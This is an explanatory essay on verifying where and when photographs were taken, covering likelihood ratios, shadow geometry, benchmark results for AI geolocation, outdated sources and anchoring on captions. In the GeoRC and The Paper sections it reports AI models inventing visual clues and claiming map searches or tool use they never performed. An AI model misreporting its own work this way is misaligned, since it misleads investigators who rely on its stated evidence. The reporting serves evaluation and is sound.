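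Once one site seems to fit, it is easy to overlook other possible locations. Di Gisi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a photograph of a park in Milan. With one prompt, the model relied on a hooded crow and the style of the lampposts, and chose the wrong Milan park, the Giardini Indro Montanelli. With another, it also considered the shape of the pond and the fences, and correctly chose Parco Sempione. Crows visit both parks, and the city may well use the same lampposts in each, so the crow and lampposts could hardly distinguish them.

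### Why one odd detail outweighs many ordinary ones

The likelihood ratio explains why the pond mattered more. A feature helps identify a place to the extent that it is more likely to be found there than at the rival places, and this matters much more than how many features match.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also misplaced a photograph of the harbour at Marzamemi in Sicily. It chose Tyre in Lebanon, citing an arched building with a flat roof, palm trees, warm evening light, a dry Mediterranean setting, small boats and a common type of Peugeot van. With a different prompt it chose a beach in Crete, with palm trees and boats again among its reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five such features is 1.2 times as probable in Tyre as in a typical rival harbour. If they were independent, the combination would be 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as probable in Tyre. The actual ratio would be lower,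 because palm trees, dry hills and flat roofs tend to occur together, so the second and third add little to the first. If the photograph had shown a breakwater with an odd bend that only one harbour in 500 has, and Tyre had one, that feature alone would have given a ratio of 500.

The features that identify a place are often small. Casapu and other expert players have recognised Panama by the yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge, and told Norway from Sweden by the length of the dashes at the edge of a road.

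Some features look more distinctive than they are. A name is good evidence of location if few places share it, so the investigator has to search for other places with the same name, and a famous one will usually come up first. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a photograph of a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. Two of the company's models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, focused on a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5 eventually answered Melbourne.

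### Why narrowing down is different from proving

Casapu chose Galicia based on features typical of the region. Such features make a region probable, but they can't identify a particular road because they are common there. Proof requires enough details specific to one site that no other site would match by chance.

How many are enough depends on how many places the investigator has searched. If N wrong sites are in the running, and three independent features each occur at a share p₁, p₂ and p₃ of them, the expected number of wrong sites that match on all three is:

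chance matches = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose there are 10,000 stretches of road in the region, and each feature occurs on one in a hundred. Matching one feature leaves about 100 wrong stretches, matching two leaves about 1, and matching three leaves 0.01. An investigator who stops at the first match on two features could therefore easily have the wrong road. A program that compares a picture with a million stretches would need a fourth feature to be as safe as an investigator using three.

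One expert answer in the GeoRC benchmark separates these levels. The player was "100%" sure that the photograph came from Argentina, thought the Córdoba mountains likely, and named Provincial Route 1 in San Luis as one good match for the angles of the ridge and the road. An investigator would treat that route as a candidate to check.

### Bellingcat's tests of AI models

Bellingcat has run three rounds of tests of AI models on this work. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* covers the first two, from 2025. In June, Bellingcat ran 500 tests with 25 of its own holiday photographs from every continent. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, and Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, beat most of the other models. In August, Bellingcat dropped five photographs it had since published and tested 24 models on the rest. It graded answers from 0 to 10, with 10 for a specific and correct place,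 such as a neighbourhood or a trail. Google's AI Mode came first, and the new GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high.

One of the August photographs showed a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models had recognised the country, and many had picked Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. But the wheel at Scheveningen stands on a pier, so checking the relative positions of the landmarks would have ruled out Scheveningen. GPT-5's two stronger versions chose a beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

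At about the same time, the Tow Center found GPT-5 better than earlier models at tracing press photographs. Those photographs were already online, so a model that searched with the image could find a copy and read the caption. Bellingcat's photographs were not online, which may explain why its result was different.

In the current round, from October 2026, Postma and Ramalho (2026, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*) gave each model 52 photographs that had never been online and were harder than those used before, and asked for a single set of coordinates for each. They tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Moonshot AI, as well as two specialised geolocation systems. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the photographs within 1 km of the true location, and the best placed more than half within 25 km.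 Postma and Ramalho judged that the models had improved markedly since 2025, but these figures don't show by how much, because the photographs and the grading had both changed.

The test was a response to Anthropic, which had written in September that the best models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The company had tested its models on 6,000 Flickr photographs without search tools. Its Mythos Preview model had a median error of 37 km and placed 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km. The median error for the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players was 151 km. Anthropic acknowledged that the players had worked on different pictures, from Street View, and could look and move around in them.

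That makes it hard to say who is better at guessing. In either case, the comparison is with people playing a game, whereas an investigator can spend days comparing buildings until they match. Superhuman guessing would help a lot with the second step of the procedure, and perhaps the third, but it would still place more than three quarters of those photographs over a kilometre from the right spot.

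Success rates also depend heavily on the pictures. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 placed 61% of images resembling social media posts within 1 km of their true location. About 85% of those images contained text. On a worldwide sample of street scenes, the same model placed only 11.6% within 100 km. A model's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the photographs.

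### Two ways to score a distance

Bellingcat used two scores in October. The first comes from GeoGuessr, which doesn't publish its formula. Researchers at Stanford worked it out from recorded results, and *PIGEON* (2023) gives it for the world map as approximately:

score = 5000 × e^(−d / 1492.7)

where d is the error in kilometres. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points. An error of 0.5 km earns 4,998 and one of 5 km earns 4,983, so the difference between the right street and another part of town is worth 15 points out of 5,000.

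Postma and Ramalho therefore added a second score, from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold reduction in error adds the same number of points, whether from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 m. The table compares the GeoGuessr score with a simple logarithmic score invented for illustration. In this simple version, an error of 10,000 km scores 0, an error of 100 m scores 100, and each tenfold improvement adds 20 points.

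| Error | GeoGuessr score | Illustrative logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 175 | 6 |
| 500 km | 3,577 | 26 |
| 50 km | 4,835 | 46 |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 66 |
| 0.5 km | 4,998 | 86 |

Most GeoGuessr points are for finding the right region, so the score is a reasonable measure of how well a model narrows down a location. The logarithmic score is better for comparing answers within a few kilometres of the true location. Neither score can show that a model found the exact spot, and an answer 500 m away may be on the wrong side of a front line.

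Average scores can also favor the less useful model. A model that is always 50 km off averages 4,835 points on the GeoGuessr scale, although it never finds the right street. A model that is exactly right on six photographs out of ten and on the wrong continent for the other four averages little more than 3,000. An investigator would probably prefer the second model, as long as its bad answers were easy to catch.

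澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) reports a similar result from a November test by fact-checkers at the Chinese news site, known in English as The Paper. They gave six systems ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country. ChatGPT, running the newer GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km and placed six photographs within 1 km. But it was more than 25 km off on three, and two less precise systems, GeoSeer and the chatbot Doubao, had higher total scores because their results were more even. Ten photographs and one attempt at each are too few to rank the systems.

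The Paper's fact-checkers had also rated the photographs for difficulty beforehand. They rated a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles as the easiest, because it showed a landmark and a clear bus stop sign. That photograph ranked only seventh by the systems' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. All six systems placed a photograph from Spain, rated medium, within 1 km of its true location. People therefore can't assume that a model has placed a photograph correctly just because it looks easy to them.

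The GeoGuessr formula also rewards guessing over declining to answer, because any guess earns more than zero. This affected the results of *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which let 23 models turn, zoom and walk through stored Street View scenes and gave 0 points for the answer "I do not know". GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 finished near the bottom, yet on one set of locations they averaged over 4,300 points for the questions they answered, though they may have answered mainly the easier ones. For an investigator, a system that declines to answer when it can't place a picture is more useful than one that always names a town, so a test for verifiers should report wrong answers and refusals separately.

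### Recognising a region and searching a street

The benchmark from Mao and colleagues also measured narrowing down a location and searching it closely as separate skills. In one task, the models had to name the country, region, city or street they were in. The five best models named the country in 22 to 24 of 27 cases, but the street in only 3 to 5 of 11. In another task, they had to find, read or count objects that weren't visible from the starting point, such as the name on a shop around the corner. No model got more than 35% of these right.

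Across the 23 models, scores for giving coordinates and for finding objects were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order on both). GPT-5.4 came third on one set of coordinate tasks but tied for 18th at finding objects. Claude Opus 4.8, the best at coordinates, did better when the researchers stopped it from moving, even though it typically looked at less than a third of its surroundings in that version. It evidently recognised places from a few cues near the horizon. Those cues are enough for a guess, but an investigator confirming a site has to look for details that might rule it out.

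On 42 rounds from GeoGuessr's world finals, Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points, compared with 4,770 for the better of the two human finalists in each round. The players had a minute per round and an interactive map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. Mythos Preview wasn't tested, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim, but it casts some doubt on how far ahead of the best players current models are.

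### Right place, wrong reasons

A model can recognise a place from a few cues, so it matters whether the cues it cites are actually in the picture. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GeoRC*. Three expert GeoGuessr players, including Casapu, wrote 800 explanations of how they had placed 500 Street View scenes. The researchers then asked AI models to place the same scenes and explain their answers.

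A language model scored each statement in the tested model's explanation from 0 to 100 for how well it agreed with the expert's explanation. The average of these scores is the precision. The same language model then scored each of the expert's statements against the tested model's explanation, which gives the recall. The combined score is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Author of the explanation | Correct country | Agreement with an expert (F1) |
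|---|---|---|
| Human experts, compared with each other | 90–97% | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 42 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 58% | 24 |
| A language model that knew the place but never saw the picture | – | 18 |
| An expert explaining a different picture | – | 2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the country about as often as the weakest of the three experts, but its explanations agreed much less with theirs. As the second-to-last row shows, a language model that knows the answer but hasn't seen the picture can still write an explanation from general knowledge, and some of it will match what an expert saw. Llama 3.2, which did have the picture, scored only slightly better.

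The F1 figures alone can't prove that a model's reasons were wrong. The experts scored only 57 against one another because they picked different clues, and a model could pick others that were equally good. The judge also didn't have the images, so it couldn't distinguish an invented clue from one the expert had left out. The researchers tried a judge that had the images, to catch invented clues, but its scores matched the experts' grading less well (a correlation of 0.50 instead of 0.69).

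The individual answers are more direct evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine. It reported very faint, blurry Cyrillic letters on a bus stop and read them as the start of the town name "Zolotonosha". It then said that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact village street, but the models in this test had no access to Google Maps or any other tool. For another scene, it identified a roadside post as the standard German design, but the road was in Czechia. Other models cited evidence such as a blue sky with white clouds, which has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for almost any pair of countries.

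So a model can name the right place and support it with evidence that isn't in the picture. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that he believes the models recognise a country implicitly and then go "hunting for evidence to support that". This would explain why the invented details so often fit the answer. But this is his interpretation, and the models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may give better explanations. Invented tool use still occurred in November 2026. In the test by The Paper, models reported using map tools, and ChatGPT answered, when asked, that it had never matched the terrain in Google Earth.

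If a model names the right country for nine out of ten similar pictures, its answer is a good lead, whatever reasons it gives. But if it would give equally convincing reasons for a wrong country, an auditor shouldn't count those reasons as corroboration.

To check each reason, an auditor can ask for a crop of the picture that shows the feature, and a satellite or street-level image, with coordinates, that shows the same feature at the proposed site. If a reason cites a sign that isn't in the picture, asking for the crop will reveal that. Asking for an image of the site would have caught the mistake about the German post in Czechia, because no stretch of road in Germany would have matched the rest of the scene.

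## Establishing when an image was taken

Once investigators know where the photographer stood, they can use the location to help work out the date and time. Cameras usually store a date in the file, but platforms often strip it. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025), a review of methods for dating digital images, also warns that this date is easy to change. The date of a post shows only that the picture existed by then. Investigators therefore look for evidence in the scene. On a sunny day, a shadow can often give the time of day to within an hour.

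### Telling the time from a shadow

The sun's elevation is its angle above the horizon. If an upright object stands on level ground, its shadow gives the elevation:

tan(elevation) = object height / shadow length

The elevation in turn depends on the place, the date and the time:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead that day. It moves from 23.4° south in December to 23.4° north in June and back. The hour angle is the time before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest, converted to degrees at 15° per hour.

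The calculation is easiest on the equator at an equinox, when latitude and declination are both zero and the formula simplifies to sin(elevation) = cos(hour angle). Suppose a 10 m pole casts a 10 m shadow. The tangent of the sun's elevation is 1, so the elevation is 45°. The hour angle is also 45°, or three hours from solar noon, so the solar time is either 09:00 or 15:00. The shadow's direction shows which, because shadows point west in the morning.

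If the shadow length could be 20% off in either direction, the true length lies between 8 m and 12 m, and the sun's elevation between 51.3° and 39.8°. The morning estimate widens to 08:39–09:25 and the afternoon estimate to 14:35–15:21, about 45 minutes each.

Errors of that size are easy to make. According to Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder*, a guide to a tool of the same name, investigators can measure a shadow's length directly from a picture only if the camera was at right angles to the shadow. From any other angle, they have to correct for perspective. Sloping ground can also cause errors. A 5° slope can change the sun's estimated elevation by up to 5°, which in the example above would shift the estimated time by 20 minutes.

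Investigators then convert solar time to clock time. They correct for longitude, which shifts solar noon by four minutes per degree, and for time zones, summer time and a seasonal drift of up to about 15 minutes.

### Two dates for one sun position

*Shadow analysis #1* (2025), from the Brussels research lab Cylab, works through a real case. A litter bin 107 cm tall cast a shadow of 140 cm, so the sun was 37.4° above the horizon. Many combinations of date and time come close to that, including 10:45 on 16 April 2025. To narrow them down, the researcher drew the line of the shadow on Google Earth and found that the sun was at 187°, slightly west of due south. They then stepped through the dates on SunCalc, a website that calculates the sun's position, and arrived at 13:13 on 18 March 2025.

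A second date fits just as well. The sun's declination passes through every value twice a year, except for its extremes at the solstices, so the sun's path on 18 March is almost the same as on 24 September. The formula puts the sun in nearly the same position over Brussels on 24 September 2024, a few minutes before 14:00 summer time. An investigator who didn't already know the season would need another clue, such as whether the trees were in leaf.

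Around midday, a shadow's direction gives the time much more precisely than its length does. In Brussels on 18 March, the sun stays within one degree of its highest point for more than an hour and a half, so the length hardly changes. The direction turns by about 19° an hour, so a 1° error in measuring it changes the estimated time by only about three minutes. Investigators need a map to measure the direction, which is one reason they usually establish the place first.

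Shadow Finder uses the same geometry to find where an image could have been taken. The user enters a date, a time, and either the sun's elevation or the object's height and shadow length. The tool marks everywhere on Earth that such a shadow could have occurred, which forms a ring around the point where the sun was directly overhead. It also shades places within a 20% error band to allow for imprecise measurements. For a shadow as long as the object is tall, the ring has a radius of about 5,000 km, and a 20% error in the length makes it about 1,300 km wide. That is too wide to identify a street, but the ring can still be used to check a claim. If somebody claims to have filmed in a town at 16:00 on a certain day and the town is far outside the ring, the place, the date or the time is wrong.

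### Earliest and latest bounds

Many pictures have no usable shadow, but investigators can still bracket the date by finding one fact that establishes the earliest day the picture could have been taken and another that establishes the latest.

The earliest possible time for an image often comes from something in it that didn't exist before then. *Temporal Image Forensics* gives the example of a car, which dates a picture to some time after production of that model began. The car doesn't set a latest possible time, because people may drive it for decades. The latest time may come from the first copy found online or the first report of an event. At al-Khamis, the broadcaster tweeted about the strike at 11:33, so the strike had happened by then.

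Construction work can establish both the earliest and latest possible dates. EBU's *Mastering video verification and chronolocation for investigative journalism* recommends comparing the scene with a series of dated satellite images. Suppose a video shows a building with a complete steel frame but no cladding. If the frame is still unfinished in a satellite image from 12 July and the cladding is up in one from 1 August, the video was filmed between those dates. The guide suggests recording the result as "Must be between July 12, 2024, and August 1, 2024, based on construction."

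Weather records can rule out some of the days in between, for instance if the street in the video is dry and it rained for most of a week. Local posts may mention a road closure or a street party that appears in the footage. A shadow also helps, because the bracket has already ruled out the twin date. It would give the time of day but wouldn't narrow the date much, since the sun's declination changes by only about 4° between 12 July and 1 August. If a provider has misdated a satellite image, the whole bracket may be wrong, so EBU asks journalists to check their result against at least two independent sources or methods.

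Some scenes contain almost no evidence of when they were photographed. Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026) discarded one such picture while collecting photographs to test AI models for *Seeing Time*. It showed a favela that had looked much the same for decades. For a picture like that, the correct answer may be an interval of thirty years.

### Programs that check a claimed time

Checking a claimed time is easier than finding an unknown one, because a program can calculate where the sun should have been and compare that with the picture. *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2018) does this using a single upright object and its shadow. The researchers tested the method on a video said to show an explosion in the Chinese city of Xuzhou at 16:50 on 15 June 2017. The sun would have been 29.1° above the horizon, making shadows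 about 1.8 times as long as the objects casting them. The shadows in the video were shorter than the objects, and the researchers estimated that the sun was between 52° and 58° above the horizon. The video had been filmed in another city, Baoding, in April.

For the main test, Li and colleagues used about 200 photographs from China, Japan and the United States and made copies with a false time, date or latitude. Their program accepted a photograph if the sun's measured position was within 9.4° of the calculated one and its elevation within 5°. It flagged 91.5% of the falsified photographs and accepted 92.5% of the genuine ones, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance was 0.925 / 0.085, or about 11. This ratio may be too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same photographs.

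They also picked the false times and dates at random, so many were far from the truth. A forger who changes the time by ten minutes will get past the program. For New York, the smallest changes that it can detect are as follows:

| True date | Change of time, from 09:00 | Change of time, from noon | Change of date, at 09:00 | Change of date, at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December | 40 minutes | 38 minutes | 33 days | 32 days |
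| 21 March | 29 minutes | 26 minutes | 16 days | 13 days |
| 21 June | 27 minutes | 16 minutes | 48 days | 40 days |

Dates are easiest to check in March because the sun's declination then changes by about 0.4° a day, while in late June it hardly changes. But the table leaves out the second date each year on which the sun has the same declination. If someone relabels a noon photograph from 21 March as one from late September, the program will accept it because the sun is in almost the same place on both dates.

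In *Content-Aware Detection of Temporal Metadata Manipulation* (2021), Padilha, Salem and colleagues trained a neural network to judge whether an outdoor photograph fits its location and a claimed hour and month, without needing a visible shadow. For every genuine example, they made a false one by replacing the photograph's timestamp with another photograph's. The network was 81.1% accurate, compared with 59.0% for an earlier method and 50% for guessing. If the errors were evenly split between true and false timestamps, the network would be about four times as likely to accept a true timestamp as a false one (a likelihood ratio of about 4). Some of the test photographs came from the same cameras as the training photographs, which probably made the task easier.

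The network also estimates 40 attributes, such as snow or dusk, once from the photograph and once from the claimed time and place. A reviewer can see where the two sets of estimates disagree, but can't recalculate the estimates by hand the way they could a shadow's angle.

### How well vision-language models tell the time

Recent tests use general-purpose AI models without that special training. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, chosen to avoid landmarks and text. The models had to say where and when each one was taken. Undergraduates and an expert group of geology and geography graduates were given the same task. In the table, "best model" means the model that did best on that row.

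| Correct answers | Best model | Undergraduates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 78% | 46% | 68% |
| Season | 66% | 69% | 87% |
| Month | 48% | 28% | 46% |
| Phase of the day, such as morning or sunset | 64% | 78% | 92% |
| Clock time, within an hour | 34% | 42% | 58% |

The best models beat the experts at naming the country and, slightly, at naming the month, but did much worse on everything that depends on the light. Most of them misjudged the time of day by about four hours on average. Even 34% is less impressive than it sounds, because the photographs cluster between 08:00 and 18:00. If they were spread evenly over those ten hours, answering "13:00" every time would be right for 20% of them.

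One model placed a photograph from Uruguay in neighbouring Argentina, which was fairly close, but confused sunrise with sunset and got the time wrong by about 11 hours. An investigator who had located the picture exactly could have avoided this by checking on a map whether the camera faced east or west.

Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, separately tested how well AI models use shadows. They cut objects and their shadows out of photographs and put them back mirrored, so that the shadows no longer matched the light in the scene. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could tell whether a visible shadow pointed left or right 92% of the time. But when shown the correct and mirrored versions side by side, it chose the correct one only 63% of the time. GPT-5 chose correctly 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people did so 91% of the time.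 Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help.

A model's opinion that the light looks right is therefore weak evidence. An AI verifier could instead record an object's height, the length and direction of its shadow, and the location, and have software like SunCalc do the trigonometry. An auditor could then repeat the measurements and the calculation separately. None of the tests described here measured how well this works.

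Models do better with years, where they can draw on what they know about events and products. Zhou and colleagues asked models for the year of 1,028 photographs taken between 1952 and 2025, after removing any that showed a written date. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact year for 56% and was off by about two years on average. GPT-5.2 gave the exact year for 41%. The researchers then converted one photograph in each of a set of pairs to greyscale and asked which was older. GPT-5.2 was right 86% of the time when the older photograph was grey, but 57% when the newer one was. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, from 88% to 79%. Anyone can remove the colour from a new picture in seconds, so a verifier shouldn't treat greyscale as a sign of age.

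Most of these tests ask for a single year or time, although the evidence often supports only a range. *GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) also scores intervals. It divides the number of years shared by the answer and the true range by the total span they cover together. If the true range is 1990–2000 and a model answers 1985–1995, they share 5 years out of 15, for a score of 0.33. Answering 1900–2000 would earn only 0.1, so the score penalizes overly wide ranges. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a system trained to give both a central date and a calibrated interval for artworks.

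Knowing when an image was taken can also help establish where it was taken. One photograph in *GTPred* shows a rally with humorous signs that refer to a member of the Beatles. The signs helped date the photograph to 1966, and the date helped place it in Union Square in San Francisco, which often hosted such gatherings in the 1960s.

### Statements that go out of date

Like a photograph, a written claim needs a date, because it can be true at one time and false at another. "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was true in 2025 but false in August 2026, because Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August whether the statement was accurate. The model ran one search that returned 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website.

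Luna and several open-weight models were tested on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. Searching helped every model, but answers based only on search-result snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. In sports, the open-weight models' snippet-only answers were out of date 20% of the time.

Some of that difference could arise because models open more pages for certain questions, but a further experiment suggests that reading the page matters. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8. The researchers found that in failed cases, Qwen3-8B internally favored a footballer's new club at first before switching to the old one in the final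 layers.

An auditor can catch many of these errors by opening the link. When models gave an outdated answer and cited a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. The PayPal answer would have passed this check because the cited article was also out of date.

A model can find the right page and still answer incorrectly. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on hard questions about fast-changing facts. The best, GPT-5.4 with web search, answered 70% correctly. Many of the questions were chosen because earlier models had failed them, so accuracy on everyday questions should be higher. To find the cause of each failure, the researchers reran the question with only the pages that contained the answer, then with the other search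 results added. The two best models most often failed because conflicting pages misled them, even though they had all the information they needed.

Trusting the newest page can fail in several ways. For example, a reader might ask who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often. Before February 2024, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea were tied with four wins each. A 2026 page might name Taylor Swift because it covers only artists. An unreliable website might also republish the old tie under a 2026 date.

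In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether dates help models recognise old evidence. They collected 317 cases in which the right answer had changed, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then gave it one genuine but outdated document. This made a Llama model change 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When instructed to follow the document, the models changed 66% and 75%. In a smaller test, one outdated document made the newer GPT-5.5 change 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

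For 50 of the cases, the researchers showed models the same document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and superseded the second. The models mostly gave the same answer both times. But once the prompt stated when the old rule had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Both models date from 2024, but the result still suggests that an explicit end date is much more useful to a verifier than a publication date.

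### What dates an answer should give

An answer should therefore state the date of its evidence and the period for which the claim holds. A good answer to the PayPal question would be: "No. Lores has been CEO since 1 March 2026, so the claim about Chriss was out of date by then. Latest source found: [date]. Checked on 8 August 2026." Like the bracket for a photograph, this gives an earliest and a latest bound that others can check. It also gives any AI system that later retrieves the answer a date by which the old claim had stopped being true, the kind of information that helped the models in the last experiment.

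Often a verifier won't find a date when a claim stopped being true, because it is still true or because nobody has reported the change. The verifier should then give the last date a source confirmed the claim, and avoid using the present tense as if it had checked that day. How long a confirmation remains useful depends on the subject. A two-year-old page is good enough for the height of a mountain, but not for a footballer's current club.

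Auditors need to date their own reference answers as well. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that grading against old answer keys marks some correct, current answers as wrong. In the question sets that Hu and colleagues used, 76% of the mistakes in the answer keys were answers that had been correct when written but no longer were.

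## How a suggested answer biases the check

Investigators receive most pictures with a caption, so they know the claimed place and date before they look for evidence of either. Under the Berkeley Protocol, by OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, they should develop several working hypotheses without favouring any of them. The protocol also recommends peer review, because investigators can select and interpret evidence in a biased way without noticing.

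### Why investigators need a second hypothesis

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured theory and to ignore or explain away evidence that doesn't. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an answer already heard. The Protocol cites guidance for forensic scientists that covers both.

Suppose someone had posted Bellingcat's photograph of the hotel at Noordwijk with the caption "Scheveningen". An investigator who asks only whether the picture fits Scheveningen will find that the beach, the hotel and the Ferris wheel all do. They might blame the camera angle for the missing pier. They can't work out a likelihood ratio, because they haven't considered how probable these features are if the caption is false. Once they add Noordwijk as a second hypothesis, the wheel proves little because it fits both towns. They then need to check whether it stands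 on a pier or behind the dunes.

Anchoring can affect measurements too. If an investigator estimates 15:00 from a shadow and the caption gives 16:00, they may measure again until the result is close enough to 16:00. If the caption had given 15:00, they would have accepted the first measurement.

The remedy is to work out the place or date before reading the claimed one:

1. A colleague removes the caption, the account name and the date of the post, and passes on only the picture.
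2. The investigator works out where or when someone took it, and writes down the answer and any alternatives.
3. They read the claim and add it to their hypotheses.
4. They look for details that would distinguish the hypotheses.
5. If they change their answer, they keep the first one on record and note the reason.

Locating an image without using its caption isn't always practical. Finding one road in a whole country can take days, and a caption that names the town may cut that to an hour. The investigator can then use the caption to find candidate sites and give a second person the list without saying which site the caption named.

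Search results depend on the query, the search engine and the account, so the Protocol advises running several queries on several engines. For example, someone who searches only for "Scheveningen Ferris wheel" will mostly get pictures of Scheveningen.

*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) sets similar written rules for an AI fact-checking agent, which must search for counter-evidence and complete a bias check before giving its verdict. But a model can follow a procedure exactly without getting more answers right, as one of the experiments below shows.

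### A true but imprecise hint

*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how much a suggestion changes a vision-language model's answer. It tested five models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL) on street photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities. In a task called GeoHint, the models had to name the neighbourhood and building in each photograph. Sometimes they received only the photograph, and sometimes the prompt began "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place between 0.5 and 6 km away. The hint was therefore true but imprecise, like those tourists often give when they ask a chatbot about a building. An answer counted as correct if it was less than 1 km off.

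The models gave the hint itself as their answer about a quarter of the time. The rate was similar for hints within 1.5 km of the photographer (27%) and hints 3 to 6 km away (25%). A model that can't locate the picture can't tell from a place name whether the hint is near or far. Moving the hint from 0.5 km to 6 km away did, however, make the typical error 2.8 times as large.

Zhang and Wang are more critical of another result. Models can often infer from a place's name whether people commonly use it to describe where they are, yet they repeated obscure reference points about as often as common ones (23% and 24%). This isn't obviously a mistake, because someone who says they are near an obscure chapel is probably quite close to it, whereas people may say they are near a famous square from much further away.

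The hint's effect depended on the photograph. Zhang and Wang called a site legible if the models placed at least half of its pictures correctly without a hint.

| | Illegible (65 sites) | Legible (44 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that named the hint | 30% | 19% |
| Median of error ÷ distance to hint, for hints 0.5–1.5 km away | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| The same, for hints 1.5–3 km away | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| The same, for hints 3–6 km away | 0.90 | 0.24 |
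| Correct answers with the hint | 22.6% | 55.2% |
| Correct answers with the hint and a warning | 23.0% | 59.2% |

A ratio of 1 means that the answer was as far from the true location as the hint was. Only 30% of answers at illegible sites named the hint, so Zhang and Wang go too far when they conclude that at these sites "the answer is the hint". Those answers have a ratio of exactly 1, and if the others fall fairly evenly above and below 1, the median will also be 1. The instructions also ruled out "unknown", so a model that couldn't place the picture had to name something, and the hint was the only name in the prompt. When Zhang and Wang allowed "unknown", 44% of answers left the building unnamed.

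The hints were true, and across all sites, a hint within 1.5 km raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 19 percentage points for four of the models and lowered it by 4 points for Gemini. Some of the gain was automatic, because repeating a hint less than 1 km away counts as correct.

Zhang and Wang classed sites as legible when the answers given without a hint were good. At these sites, only Gemini did clearly worse with a nearby hint than without one, by about 8 points, when they used half of the no-hint answers to classify the sites and the other half for the comparison. Three models had seemed to do worse when the same answers were used for both, but some of those answers were probably lucky, which would exaggerate the drop.

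To reduce the models' reliance on the hint, the researchers tried a prompt that warned that the location the user mentioned might be inaccurate and told the model to rely mainly on the picture. The models then named the hinted location less often at both legible and illegible sites. But their accuracy rose only at legible sites, by 3.94 points, while the change of 0.46 points at illegible sites could easily be chance. A model that can't get the location from the picture has no better evidence to use in place of the hint. The warning also made answers a little vaguer, with fewer identifying a particular building.

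Another version of the experiment made three of the models fill in a checklist before answering. The checklist covered infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain, and drew on the expert explanations that Talreja and colleagues had collected. The models filled it in almost every time, and wrote "not visible" for 21% to 30% of the vegetation entries. Accuracy didn't change at illegible sites and rose by a statistically insignificant 1 point at legible ones. Human investigators also start by listing what is visible, but preferably before they hear a suggested place. The models had already read the hint when they filled in the checklist, so the experiment doesn't show whether a checklist completed without the hint would help.

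### Accepting or rejecting a claimed place

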